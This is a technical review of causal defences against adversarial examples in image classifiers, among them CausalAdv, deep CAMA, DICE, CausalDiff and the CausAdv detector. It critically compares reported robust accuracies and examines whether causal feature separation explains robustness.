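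In December 2025, *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* still treated logit adjustment and a loss weighted by class frequency as the two prominent losses with a guarantee for balanced accuracy. TSCNet's 88.7% on CIFAR-100-LT, published in August 2025, shows that a method with causal components could compete with the non-causal methods of that time. Neither this result nor the older ones on ImageNet-LT establish which method leads in 2026.

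## Defence against adversarial examples

An attacker designs adversarial examples to make a particular network fail. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), raises or lowers every colour value by ε, whichever increases the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the limit. The standard defence, adversarial training, makes such attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the results correctly:

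minimise the average over training images of max loss(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Researchers then report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack.

### Whether attacks exploit spurious features

Causal defences start from a claim about why attacks work. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) traces the vulnerability to spurious correlations between the label and "style", meaning everything in an image unrelated to its content. In its graph, content causes both the image and the label, while style causes only the image (Y ← C → X ← S). Style and label become correlated once the image is known, as do the setting and the label in Mao and colleagues' graph. A network can learn this correlation, and an attacker can then add a perturbation that reverses it. On this view, a network that predicted from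 content alone would be safe, because a change too small to see does not alter the content.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied what the exploited features are. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary images, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted alteration. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a feature f with mean 0 and variance 1, the conditions are:

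useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

An invented example shows how a feature can be useful, brittle and invisible at once. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that a fixed pattern makes each value one step brighter or darker than average in photographs of cows, and does the reverse in photographs of camels. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 steps, so nobody could see the pattern. A classifier can still detect it by adding up the deviations from average, after reversing the sign of those values that the pattern makes darker in cows. The total averages 3,072 for cows and −3,072 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1,109, so its sign identifies the animal 99.7% of the time. If an attacker moves every value in the cow photographs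 two steps against the pattern, their average total becomes −3,072 and the classifier mistakes 99.7% of them for camels.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that real photographs contain features of this kind.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a new class and altered the image slightly until the network predicted that class.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label, so that the labels looked wrong to a person.
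4. They trained a second network on these images from scratch and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, under which every cat, for example, might be labelled "deer". They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
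| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed relabelling rule, a network that learned from the visible objects would call every cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. The trained network reached 43.7%, which it could only do by learning from the invisible alterations, so those alterations must contain information that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs.

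Yonggang Zhang and his colleagues cite this experiment to support their hypothesis, but it fits their graph badly. The graph has no common cause of style and content, so style by itself carries no information about the label. A feature that predicts the label by itself must therefore depend on content. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some brittle features respond to small patterns entangled with visible ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. A fine texture in a cat's fur would be part of the cat, and calling it spurious means only that people do not rely on it.

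The meadow behind a cow stops predicting "cow" when the photographer moves to a beach, but a feature of this kind, such as a faint pattern in the fur, may predict "cat" equally well in every country. Invariant risk minimisation would then give no grounds for discarding it. Attacked images are the only environment in which it fails, which helps to explain why most causal defences train on them.

### Attacks that use no predictive feature

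Ilyas and colleagues noted that attacks can also succeed without predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often this happens. They first repeated the relabelling experiment, with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), then trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an attack on the original also changes the copies' predictions, it has probably altered a feature that all of them learned from the data. If the copies' predictions barely change, the attack has exploited a flaw in the original's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

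In 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 3/255, the copies' average output changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. With the usual limit of 8/255, this share was only 0.2%, so nearly all successful attacks of that strength on an ordinary network alter predictive features. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was still 36.6%, although far fewer attacks succeeded. Its robust accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

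Adversarial training also changed which features the network used. Altering those features took an average change of about 13/255, compared with 3/255 for an ordinary network.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove brittle features from a dataset by keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, ordinary training on the cleaned images gave 42.2% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 3/255, up from 3.7%, but only 2.0% at 8/255. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), had interpreted this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because their analysis suggests that robust features are partly made of brittle ones, which the new network learns again from the cleaned images. If so, a causal defence has to control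 what the network learns throughout training.

### Deep CAMA: explaining the alteration

Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that does not require training on adversarial examples. Their deep causal manipulation augmented model (deep CAMA) learns to generate images from three causes: the label Y; a style Z, such as a person's handwriting, that nobody can change from outside; and a manipulation M, such as shifting or rotating the image.

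p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m)

Z and M are unobserved, so deep CAMA trains two further networks to estimate them. One estimates M from the image alone, and the other estimates Z from the image, the label and M. For unaltered training images, the method sets M to zero, which amounts to the intervention do(m = 0). If the training set also includes altered images, the model infers M for them, and the training data need not specify what the alteration was.

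To classify an image, deep CAMA computes how well it can account for the image under each possible label. Suppose someone has shifted a handwritten 7 upwards. The model estimates a value of M to represent the shift, samples handwriting styles and computes a log-likelihood of −100 for "7" and −103 for "1". If the other labels fit much worse, the softmax of these scores gives "7" a probability of 95%.

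Deep CAMA can adapt at test time to kinds of manipulation it has not learned. It uses unlabelled test images to adjust the parts of the network that deal with M, while the parts that describe how digits and handwriting produce images stay fixed. In a test on digits, 1% of the shifted test images was enough for it to learn a vertical shift. Training on images shifted in one direction made an ordinary network worse at handling shifts in the other, but deep CAMA stayed accurate.

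Deep CAMA was much more accurate than an ordinary network on handwritten digits altered by FGSM and PGD attacks, and adapting it at test time added another 20 to 40 percentage points. For photographs, Cheng Zhang and colleagues tested only whether it could tell airplanes from frogs, because comparable generative classifiers got fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. Deep CAMA was 88.85% accurate on unaltered images of the two classes, while an ordinary convolutional network was 95.60% accurate. Deep CAMA resisted attacks better than the convolutional network, and adaptation mostly added 5 to 8 percentage points.

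None of these comparisons included a network trained adversarially, which is the standard defence, so they do not show an improvement over it. The attacks also stayed fixed while the model adapted to them using all the attacked test images, whereas a real attacker could take the adaptation into account. More fundamentally, Cheng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes gradient-based attacks, because their graph treats M as independent of the label and these attacks depend on both the label and the network.

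### CausalAdv: adversarial training with a second classifier

CausalAdv includes the attack in its causal graph. The image, the label and the network's weights cause the perturbation E, which is added to the image to produce the attacked image. Setting E to zero gives the distribution of ordinary data, and letting the attacker choose E gives the adversarial distribution. The method tries to make the relation between label and image the same in both distributions, along with the relation between label, image and style.

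It obtains the style from the network's own feature vector r, in three steps.

1. The final layer multiplies r by a weight matrix to get the class scores. With 512 features and 10 classes, these scores depend on at most 10 directions in r, which count as content.
2. The remaining directions, at least 502 of them, count as style. CausalAdv projects r onto them, with an adjustment for correlations between features.
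3. It adds Gaussian noise to the projection to represent other possible styles. A second linear classifier then predicts the label from the result.

The method does not need to sample the noise, because a formula gives an upper bound on the average loss. When the right class is i, the formula adds (σ²/2)‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖² to the score of each wrong class j, where w is the second classifier's weights and σ is the noise strength. This penalises a classifier that uses large weight differences to separate classes.

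With h for the main classifier and g for the style classifier, the complete loss is:

loss(h, attacked) + γ loss(h, unaltered) + λ [loss(g, attacked) + β loss(g, unaltered)]

If γ and λ are zero, only the first term remains, which is ordinary adversarial training in the form developed by Aleksander Madry and co-workers. Yonggang Zhang and colleagues point this out, and also show that a variant of their loss reduces to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that compares the predictions for attacked images with those for unaltered ones. CausalAdv adds the part in square brackets, which trains the backbone so that the style directions also predict the label correctly under attack, rather than removing label information from them.

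CausalAdv-M builds on Madry's method, and CausalAdv-T builds on TRADES. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients, while the fourth uses only the network's outputs. WRN-34-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| Method | Unaltered, ResNet-18 | PGD with 20 steps, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
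| Madry | 83.56% | 51.92% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 54.09% |

Under AutoAttack, the extra terms added 2.0 points to Madry's method and 1.6 to TRADES. These are modest but real improvements on a strong baseline, though CausalAdv-M lost 3.1 points on unaltered images with the smaller network. Part of the benefit seems to be protection against overfitting. The ResNet-18 figures come from the best point in training. By the end, accuracy under PGD had fallen from 51.9% to 46.4% for Madry's method, but only from 54.4% to 51.8% for CausalAdv-M.

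It is less clear whether the causal split produced the gain. A second classifier with noisy inputs might help regardless of which directions it used. A control with randomly chosen directions would distinguish between the two explanations.

### DICE: masking pixels and borrowing context

DICE, short for domain-attack invariant causal learning, comes from Ren, Chen and co-workers (2022). It works on pixels, where CausalAdv works on features. It computes how strongly the loss depends on each pixel, treats the most influential pixels as causal and masks them out. What remains of the image becomes a context sample, which DICE stores. It then combines each new image with stored samples and averages over them, as an approximation to the back-door formula:

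P(Y|do(X)) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ P(Y|X, sₖ)

If DICE draws the K samples regardless of the new image's class, as the formula requires, the average for a photograph of a cow includes contexts from images of ships and birds as well as cows.

The weak point of DICE is its mask, which relies on gradients. A gradient measures what the current network responds to, which may not be what defines the label. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, the grass would have large gradients and DICE would keep it as causal. Attacks also follow the loss gradient, so the pixels that the mask marks as most causal may also be the most useful to an attacker. Training on attacked images can correct this over time, but the correction then comes from adversarial training, not the mask.

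### Why the choice of attack decides the result

A classifier's robust accuracy is its accuracy when each image is altered in the worst permitted way. There are too many permitted alterations to test them all, so accuracy against any particular attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A defence that scores 80% against projected gradient descent (PGD) may score 10% against a better attack.

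Some defences score well because they disable the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Tiny changes to a value then almost never change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can still attack by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique called EOT.

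Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called such failures "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and broke defences that had passed earlier tests. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and co-workers argued for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for each defence with full knowledge of how it works. AutoAttack is stronger than a single run of PGD, but it is a fixed set of attacks and cannot replace an adaptive one.

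Yonggang Zhang and colleagues ran several of these checks on CausalAdv-M. If its gradients were useless, a one-step attack might do as well as an iterative one, and an attacker without access to the network might do better than one with access. Instead, accuracy was lower under the iterative attack, PGD (51.82%), than under the one-step attack, FGSM (59.17%), and it was highest when the attacker could not see the network (83.65%). An adaptive attack, which added CausalAdv's own loss to the attacker's objective, lowered accuracy only to 51.68%. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%, so the adaptive attack was not the strongest one available. Still, there is no sign in these results that the defence's accuracy depends on useless gradients.

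Certified defences prove, for each image, a radius within which no alteration can change the prediction. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2025) connects this guarantee with context shift. A network that relies on backgrounds makes more mistakes when they change between domains, and the certified radius for a mistake is zero. Its correct predictions also become less confident, which shrinks their radii. Learning causal features could therefore preserve the guarantee in unfamiliar settings. However, certified radii are usually small, and *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why such defences have limited practical use.

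### CausalDiff: purifying an image and inferring its causes

CausalDiff returns to deep CAMA's idea of explaining an image by its causes, with a much stronger generator. An encoder turns the image into two vectors, one for the causal features C and one for everything else, S. (The paper calls them S and Z.) A diffusion model then has to remove noise from the image with the help of both. Inside it, S multiplies the feature maps and C is added to them:

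h′ = scale(S) · h + shift(C)

The training objective, written with I for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is:

maximise I(X; C, S) + I(Y; C) − I(C; S) − λ I(X; C, S)

The first term makes C and S describe the image well, and the second makes C predict the label. The third keeps C and S from carrying the same information. The last limits how much detail the two vectors hold, so they can carry less of an attacker's perturbation. The last term opposes the first, but CausalDiff approximates them differently, so they do not simply merge. Unlike CausalAdv, CausalDiff trains only on unaltered images.

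Classifying a test image takes three steps.

1. Purification changes the image slightly, five times, to make it more typical of the images that the diffusion model has learned. It uses only low noise levels, to preserve detail.
2. Causal inference starts from the encoder's estimates of C and S and adjusts them ten times, so that the diffusion model reconstructs the purified image better.
3. A classifier predicts the label from C alone.

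With the paper's settings, this takes about a hundred passes through the diffusion model per image, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one pass through a single network.

Mingkun Zhang and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data built to match their graph. Under a strong attack, a causal model that separated C from S was 71.8% accurate, compared with 61.4% for one that kept them in a single vector. They then tested CausalDiff on 512 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker compute gradients through the whole pipeline, including purification. They ran AutoAttack twice, once with the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value and once with a limit of 0.5 on the overall length of the change. They also used StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

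| Method | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, length 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 5.53% | 27.54% |
| CausalAdv-M | 70.22% | 24.36% | 49.10% | 48.60% |
| CausalAdv-T | 83.71% | 8.76% | 21.95% | 75.60% |
| DICE | 82.85% | 37.51% | 41.58% | 82.46% |
| RDC (diffusion classifier, not causal) | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
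| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| CausalDiff, causal inference only | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |

CausalDiff led under every attack. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it was 12.1 points ahead of adversarial training and 7.3 ahead of RDC, which also purifies the image and then checks which label explains it best. The sampling error with 512 images is about 1.7 points, so these leads are too large to be due to chance. The biggest difference was under StAdv, where adversarial training gave almost no protection, although it did protect the network against the kind of attack used in training.

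The last two rows show that causal inference did not achieve this alone. At 8/255, causal inference without purification scored 1.8 points lower than adversarial training. Adding purification, which is not a causal method, raised the score by 13.9 points. Causal inference was more useful when the limit applied to the length of the change. It scored 84.96% there, slightly above the 84.77% of a network adversarially trained for that limit.

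The StAdv result with causal inference only is suspicious because accuracy is the same as on unaltered images. The attack seems to have had no effect, either because the model resists it completely or because the gradient was broken. Other results in the paper show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. DiffPure, an earlier purification method, was 81.40% accurate under BPDA with EOT but only 53.12% under AutoAttack at the same limit. CausalDiff scored 88.48% and 83.01% respectively. CausalDiff combines random noise with repeated optimisation, which makes accurate gradients difficult to compute, so an attack designed for it could well lower its accuracy further.

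The scores for the older causal defences are also hard to reconcile with those reported earlier. Under AutoAttack, CausalAdv-M scored 51.56% in its own paper and 24.36% here, and CausalAdv-T scored 54.09% and 8.76%. Sampling error cannot explain gaps of 27 and 45 percentage points. The two evaluations may have used different networks or different attacks. CausalAdv-M's accuracy on unaltered images is unusually low here, which would fit a difference in networks. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither paper's scores are a safe basis for ranking CausalAdv against other methods.

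The results on other datasets are closer. On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff's robust accuracy was 56.25% and RDC's was 53.12%, a difference of 16 images, but RDC was nearly 15 points more accurate on unaltered images. On German traffic signs, CausalDiff's robust accuracy was 80.86% at 8/255, about 6 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network.

### CausAdv: detecting attacked images

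A detector only needs to recognise that an image has been attacked, not classify it correctly. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024; revised January 2026) presents a detector that works on an existing convolutional network without further training. It is unrelated to CausalAdv, despite the similar name. The detector removes each filter in the last convolutional layer in turn and scores the filter by how much the probability of the predicted class falls. A filter counts as causal if its score is positive. For example, if removing a filter lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the filter has a score of 0.05 and counts as causal.

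For each class, Debbi also computes the scores for a prototype, the image that the network classifies with the most confidence. Four rules then mark an image as suspicious:

- It has no causal filters, or very few.
- Its scores correlate poorly with those of the predicted class's prototype.
- Too few of its filters have a score of exactly zero.
- Its most important filters are not among the prototype's most important ones.

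These interventions are real in the sense that the method switches filters off. But they show which filters cause the network's output, not which features in the image define the label. For example, if a network recognised cows by the grass around them, its filters for grass would be causal.

Debbi tested the method on 6,000 ImageNet images with perturbations limited to 8/255, and reports detection rates of 82% to 91% for FGSM, 83% to 86% for PGD and 100% for the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. Four other defences mostly detected less than a third of the adversarial images. All the BIM images failed the first rule because none of their filters had a positive score. This would happen if the attack had pushed the probability of the wrong class so close to 1 that removing a single filter could not lower it noticeably. If so, an attacker could avoid detection by stopping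 earlier.

False alarms are a serious problem. The detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rates, because a detector that flagged every image would catch every attack. Under the correlation rule, only 4,211 of 6,000 unaltered images matched their prototype, so the rule would reject 30% of ordinary photographs. When the rule on important filters required an image's top three filters to be among the prototype's top ten, only 1,400 unaltered images passed, so it would reject 77%. The correlation rule did better on CIFAR-10, where it rejected 10% of unaltered images.

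Debbi reports a detection rate of 34% for the targeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label, but the rate calculated from the paper's counts is 66%. The paper reports no test against an attack designed to evade the detector. An attacker could try to change the label while keeping the filter scores close to those of the target class's prototype.

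### Causal defences among the leading methods

In CausalDiff's own 2024 comparison, a causal method had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 83.01%. The baselines in that comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so it does not show which method leads in 2026. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking, does not show this directly either, because its rules favour classifiers that give the same output every time and do no optimisation at test time, which leaves out designs like CausalDiff and deep CAMA. CausalAdv is an ordinary network at test time and could be ranked there, but its best published AutoAttack score of 54.09% is well below the 70.90% that adversarial training with generated images reached in the CausalDiff comparison.

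Causal defences have even fewer results on ImageNet. The main image results for Deep CAMA, CausalAdv and CausalDiff are on digits, traffic signs and small photographs. Debbi names the lack of tests on large datasets as a common limitation of causal defences. CausAdv uses ImageNet, but it detects attacks and does not classify the attacked images. None of these four methods therefore has a robust accuracy that can be compared with those of the leading ImageNet classifiers.

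## Does better separation make a classifier more robust?

In 2023, Ness and colleagues measured how well four causal networks (deep CAMA, CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE) separated causal from spurious information, and how much accuracy each lost under attack. Networks with better separation lost less accuracy, and the correlation was strong. However, the networks were also trained differently, which could explain much of the correlation.

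### Measuring separation in real photographs

Researchers can vary one factor at a time in artificial images and see which parts of the network's representation change. They can't do this with photographs, so Ness and colleagues used two measures that require only the images and the network's C and S signals.

Distance correlation measures how strongly two signals depend on each other. It takes four steps.

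1. For every pair of images, compute the distance between their C signals and the distance between their S signals. This gives two tables.
2. Centre each table by subtracting the row and column averages from every entry and adding back the overall average.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry, average the products and take the square root.
4. Divide by the value that would result if each signal were compared with itself (the geometric mean of the two).

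The result is between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the signals are independent. Ness and colleagues define separation as 1 minus this number.

Suppose C takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and S is always the square of C. The ordinary correlation is zero, because S is the same at C = −1 and C = 1, yet C determines S completely. The distance correlation is 0.56, so the separation is 0.44.

The other measure tests how much a signal reveals about the pixels. One decoder network learns to rebuild the image from the signal. A second gets only a constant input, so it can only produce an average image. The score is roughly the share of the second decoder's squared error that the signal removes. Suppose the second decoder's error is 0.12, mostly because some photographs are bright and others dark. A signal that holds only the brightness might reduce the error to 0.03, for a score of 0.75. One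 that holds only the name of the animal might reduce it to 0.114, for a score of 0.05, although a classifier needs the animal and not the brightness.

### Separation and accuracy under attack

Ness and colleagues rebuilt CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE with the same ResNet-18 backbone but kept deep CAMA's generative design. They trained each network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over all three.

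| Network | Separation of C and S | Distance correlation, image and C | Distance correlation, image and S | Pixel information in C | Pixel information in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | 0.917 | 0.442 | 0.711 | 0.156 | 0.368 |
| CausalAdv | 0.819 | 0.524 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| DICE | 0.424 | 0.634 | 0.587 | 0.455 | 0.275 |
| CaaM | 0.132 | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.415 | 0.460 |

The attacker had full access to each network and used seven attack settings. Four were PGD attacks, with 20 or 40 steps and the change to the image limited to either 8/255 per colour value or 1.0 in overall length. Two were Carlini-Wagner attacks with 20 or 40 steps, and the last was FGSM. "Attacked" accuracy below is the average over all seven.

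| Dataset | Network | Separation | Unaltered | Attacked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep CAMA | 0.916 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 13.8 |
| MNIST | CausalAdv | 0.715 | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.9 |
| MNIST | DICE | 0.743 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 2.1 |
| MNIST | CaaM | 0.016 | 99.6% | 18.3% | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep CAMA | 0.930 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CausalAdv | 0.845 | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 |
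| CIFAR-10 | DICE | 0.332 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CaaM | 0.064 | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep CAMA | 0.905 | 15.2% | 9.2% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CausalAdv | 0.896 | 52.4% | 23.7% | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DICE | 0.196 | 52.1% | 22.3% | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CaaM | 0.315 | 54.7% | 1.7% | 53.0 |

Across these twelve results, better separation went with a smaller loss of accuracy, both in points (r = −0.820, p = 0.001) and as a share of unaltered accuracy (r = −0.720, p = 0.008). More pixel information in S went with a larger relative loss (r = 0.597, p = 0.040). Ness and colleagues call the link between separation and loss strong evidence that causal separation helps robustness.

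### Other explanations for the correlation

CausalAdv and DICE were trained on attacked images, but CaaM was not. The training attacks were PGD with a limit of 8/255, as in three of the seven test settings. Ordinary networks nearly always fail under attacks this strong, so separation isn't needed to explain CaaM's 4.5% on CIFAR-10. Without CaaM's three results, the correlation between separation and the loss in points weakens to −0.48, which is not significant with nine results.

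Deep CAMA, at the other end of the scale, classified only 15.2% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly, so its accuracy could not fall by more than 15.2 points. By this measure it was the most robust network on that dataset, but CausalAdv classified more than twice as many attacked images correctly. Separation has no significant correlation with accuracy on attacked images (r = 0.429). Using relative loss reduces the problem created by this limit, but the correlation between separation and relative loss is only −0.36 without CaaM.

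The p-value also assumes that the twelve results are independent, although they come from four designs. Averaging each design's results over the datasets leaves four points. Their correlation is −0.89, but with so few points the p-value is 0.11.

CausalAdv and DICE are the fairest pair to compare because they share a backbone and were both trained on attacks. On CIFAR-100, their separation scores were 0.896 and 0.196, but their losses differed by 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10, their separation scores differed by 0.51, and CausalAdv lost 4.5 points less. If separation has an effect here, it is small compared with the difference between either network and CaaM.

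The tables don't include an ordinary ResNet-18 or a network with plain adversarial training, so they can't show whether CaaM's weak separation made it more vulnerable than an ordinary network. They also can't show whether separation made CausalAdv more robust than training on attacks alone would have.

A network can also get a high separation score without having separated anything. If S were random noise, it would be independent of C, and the score would be close to 1. CausalAdv's S stream is fairly close to random noise, with almost no pixel information and a distance correlation of only 0.128 with the image. In deep CAMA, the C signal that Ness and colleagues measured is a code computed from the label, while S is a random sample from the model's estimate of style. These two would be nearly independent in any model of this type that worked as intended. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that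 other researchers might have chosen different signals to represent C and S, and that four designs and three fairly simple datasets are too few for definite conclusions.

They also tracked separation during training, for deep CAMA on CIFAR-10 and DICE on CIFAR-100. They report that it fell as training progressed, but that late in DICE's training it rose again while accuracy under PGD fell, possibly because of overfitting. This would mean that more separation went with less robustness within a single design. Their account is hard to interpret, though, because they also describe the initial fall as the kind of separation the designs encourage, which would make sense only if the curve showed dependence between the signals.

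### Whether training on attacks produces separation

Adversarial training might improve both robustness and separation, even if neither causes the other. Research on a related kind of separation makes this plausible. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and rebuild them. When they changed the data so that the networks packed in more features, the networks generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks on attacks, the features overlapped less. In ResNet-18, they could test only how training on attacks affects overlap. The adversarially trained networks had internal signals that were easier to break down into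 separate features, which they take as an indirect sign of less overlap.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap by making the network drop brittle features. In a test with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four settings, while ordinary networks dropped none at two of those settings. The test's design made this outcome likely, because the permitted attack was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take.

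These studies measure overlap among all features, not specifically between causal and spurious ones. A network could have no superposition and still represent a spurious feature, such as the meadow, in its own direction. But the studies show that training on attacks can reorganise a representation even when the network has no causal design, so studies of separation need to hold that training constant.

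### Why perfect separation can get a low score

Distance correlation has a further problem when the causal and spurious features are correlated in the world, which is when causal networks are meant to help. In the invented collection of cows and camels, outline and background point to the same animal in 77% of photographs. A network that separated the two perfectly, with exactly the outline in its C stream and exactly the background in its S stream, would have a distance correlation of 0.54 and a separation of 0.46, about the same as DICE. If the outlines were always clear, the network would recognize the animal better, but outline and background would agree 95% of the time and the separation would fall to 0.10, below CaaM's average.

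*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when training forces such signals to be independent. The model had to recover two quantities from slightly noisy measurements. The quantities had a correlation of 0.8 in training and none in the test. The table shows how much of the variance in these quantities each version explained.

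| Requirement on the two signals | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent overall | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent once either true quantity is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without an independence requirement, the model uses each quantity to correct the noise in the other, which fails when the correlation disappears. Requiring full independence is worse, because two accurate signals have to be as correlated as the quantities they describe. Requiring conditional independence removes only the dependence that the true quantities do not explain. For the cows and camels, this would mean comparing outline and background within each species, where they are independent, so the intended network would get a perfect separation score.

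### Varying the separation alone

A test of whether separation causes robustness would vary the separation and keep everything else the same. One could train the same backbone, with a C stream and an S stream, on the same images and the same kind of attacks, varying only the weight of a penalty on dependence between the streams within each class. Each weight would need several training runs from different random starts.

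The experiment would also need two controls. A network with no S stream would show what adversarial training achieves alone, and a network with the same penalty between two arbitrary halves of its features would show whether any such constraint helps. The researchers would have to check that S still contains information about the image, and compare networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images. They would also need attacks adapted to each network, because measured robustness can depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, Deep CAMA kept far more of its accuracy in the 2023 study than under AutoAttack in the later CausalDiff comparison.

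Mingkun Zhang and colleagues came close to this design when they varied the weight of CausalDiff's separation term. With purification switched off, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 65.04% without the term to 69.14% with the best weight, or 21 more correct answers on 512 images. Accuracy on unaltered images improved too. Larger weights made the diffusion model collapse, so they could test only a narrow range. A gap of this size could also partly reflect differences between training runs.

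Another of their tests suggests that the way a network infers C matters much more than separation. When they skipped the step that adjusts C and S to reconstruct the image, and classified from the encoder's first estimate of C, accuracy was 91.99% on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack. The encoder had been trained the same way, including the separation term, but the attacker could alter the image so that the encoder computed the wrong C.

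The paper's experiment on artificial data gave similar results. The average length of the change needed to flip a prediction was 2.14 for an ordinary classifier, 9.58 for a causal model that kept everything in one vector, and 10.64 for one that separated C from S. Most of the improvement came from modelling how the data arise, and separation added a little more.

### Separation under context shift

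The evidence is better for shifts in context, where researchers can label the spurious feature and control how strongly it matches the class. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used three tasks:

- telling digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with stroke thickness as the spurious feature
- finding fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature
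- finding deposits in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the spurious feature

The spurious feature matched the class in 95% of training images but only 5% of images in the hardest test. Each network produced four numbers per image, two for predicting the class and two for predicting the spurious feature. Most of the methods penalized dependence between the two pairs. Müller and Berens measured leakage as a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the spurious feature from the class pair, so 50% means no leakage. The other figure in each cell is the AUC in the hardest test.

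| Method | Digits | Radiographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80%, 0.88 | 85%, 0.46 | 84%, 0.74 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 64%, 0.92 | 76%, 0.49 | 77%, 0.88 |
| Mutual information penalty | 48%, 0.98 | 52%, 0.85 | 53%, 0.97 |
| Rebalancing | 84%, 0.97 | 67%, 0.84 | 80%, 0.90 |
| Rebalancing + distance correlation | 52%, 0.98 | 54%, 0.85 | 55%, 0.98 |
| Rebalancing + maximum mean discrepancy | 98%, 0.97 | 60%, 0.77 | 96%, 0.93 |

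Within each task, the first three rows use the same images and backbone. On the radiographs, the distance correlation penalty reduced leakage and improved the AUC only marginally. The mutual information penalty removed nearly all the leakage, and the AUC rose from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.85. One would expect this pattern if separation caused the robustness, but the mutual information method also trained for much longer (52 minutes compared with 6).

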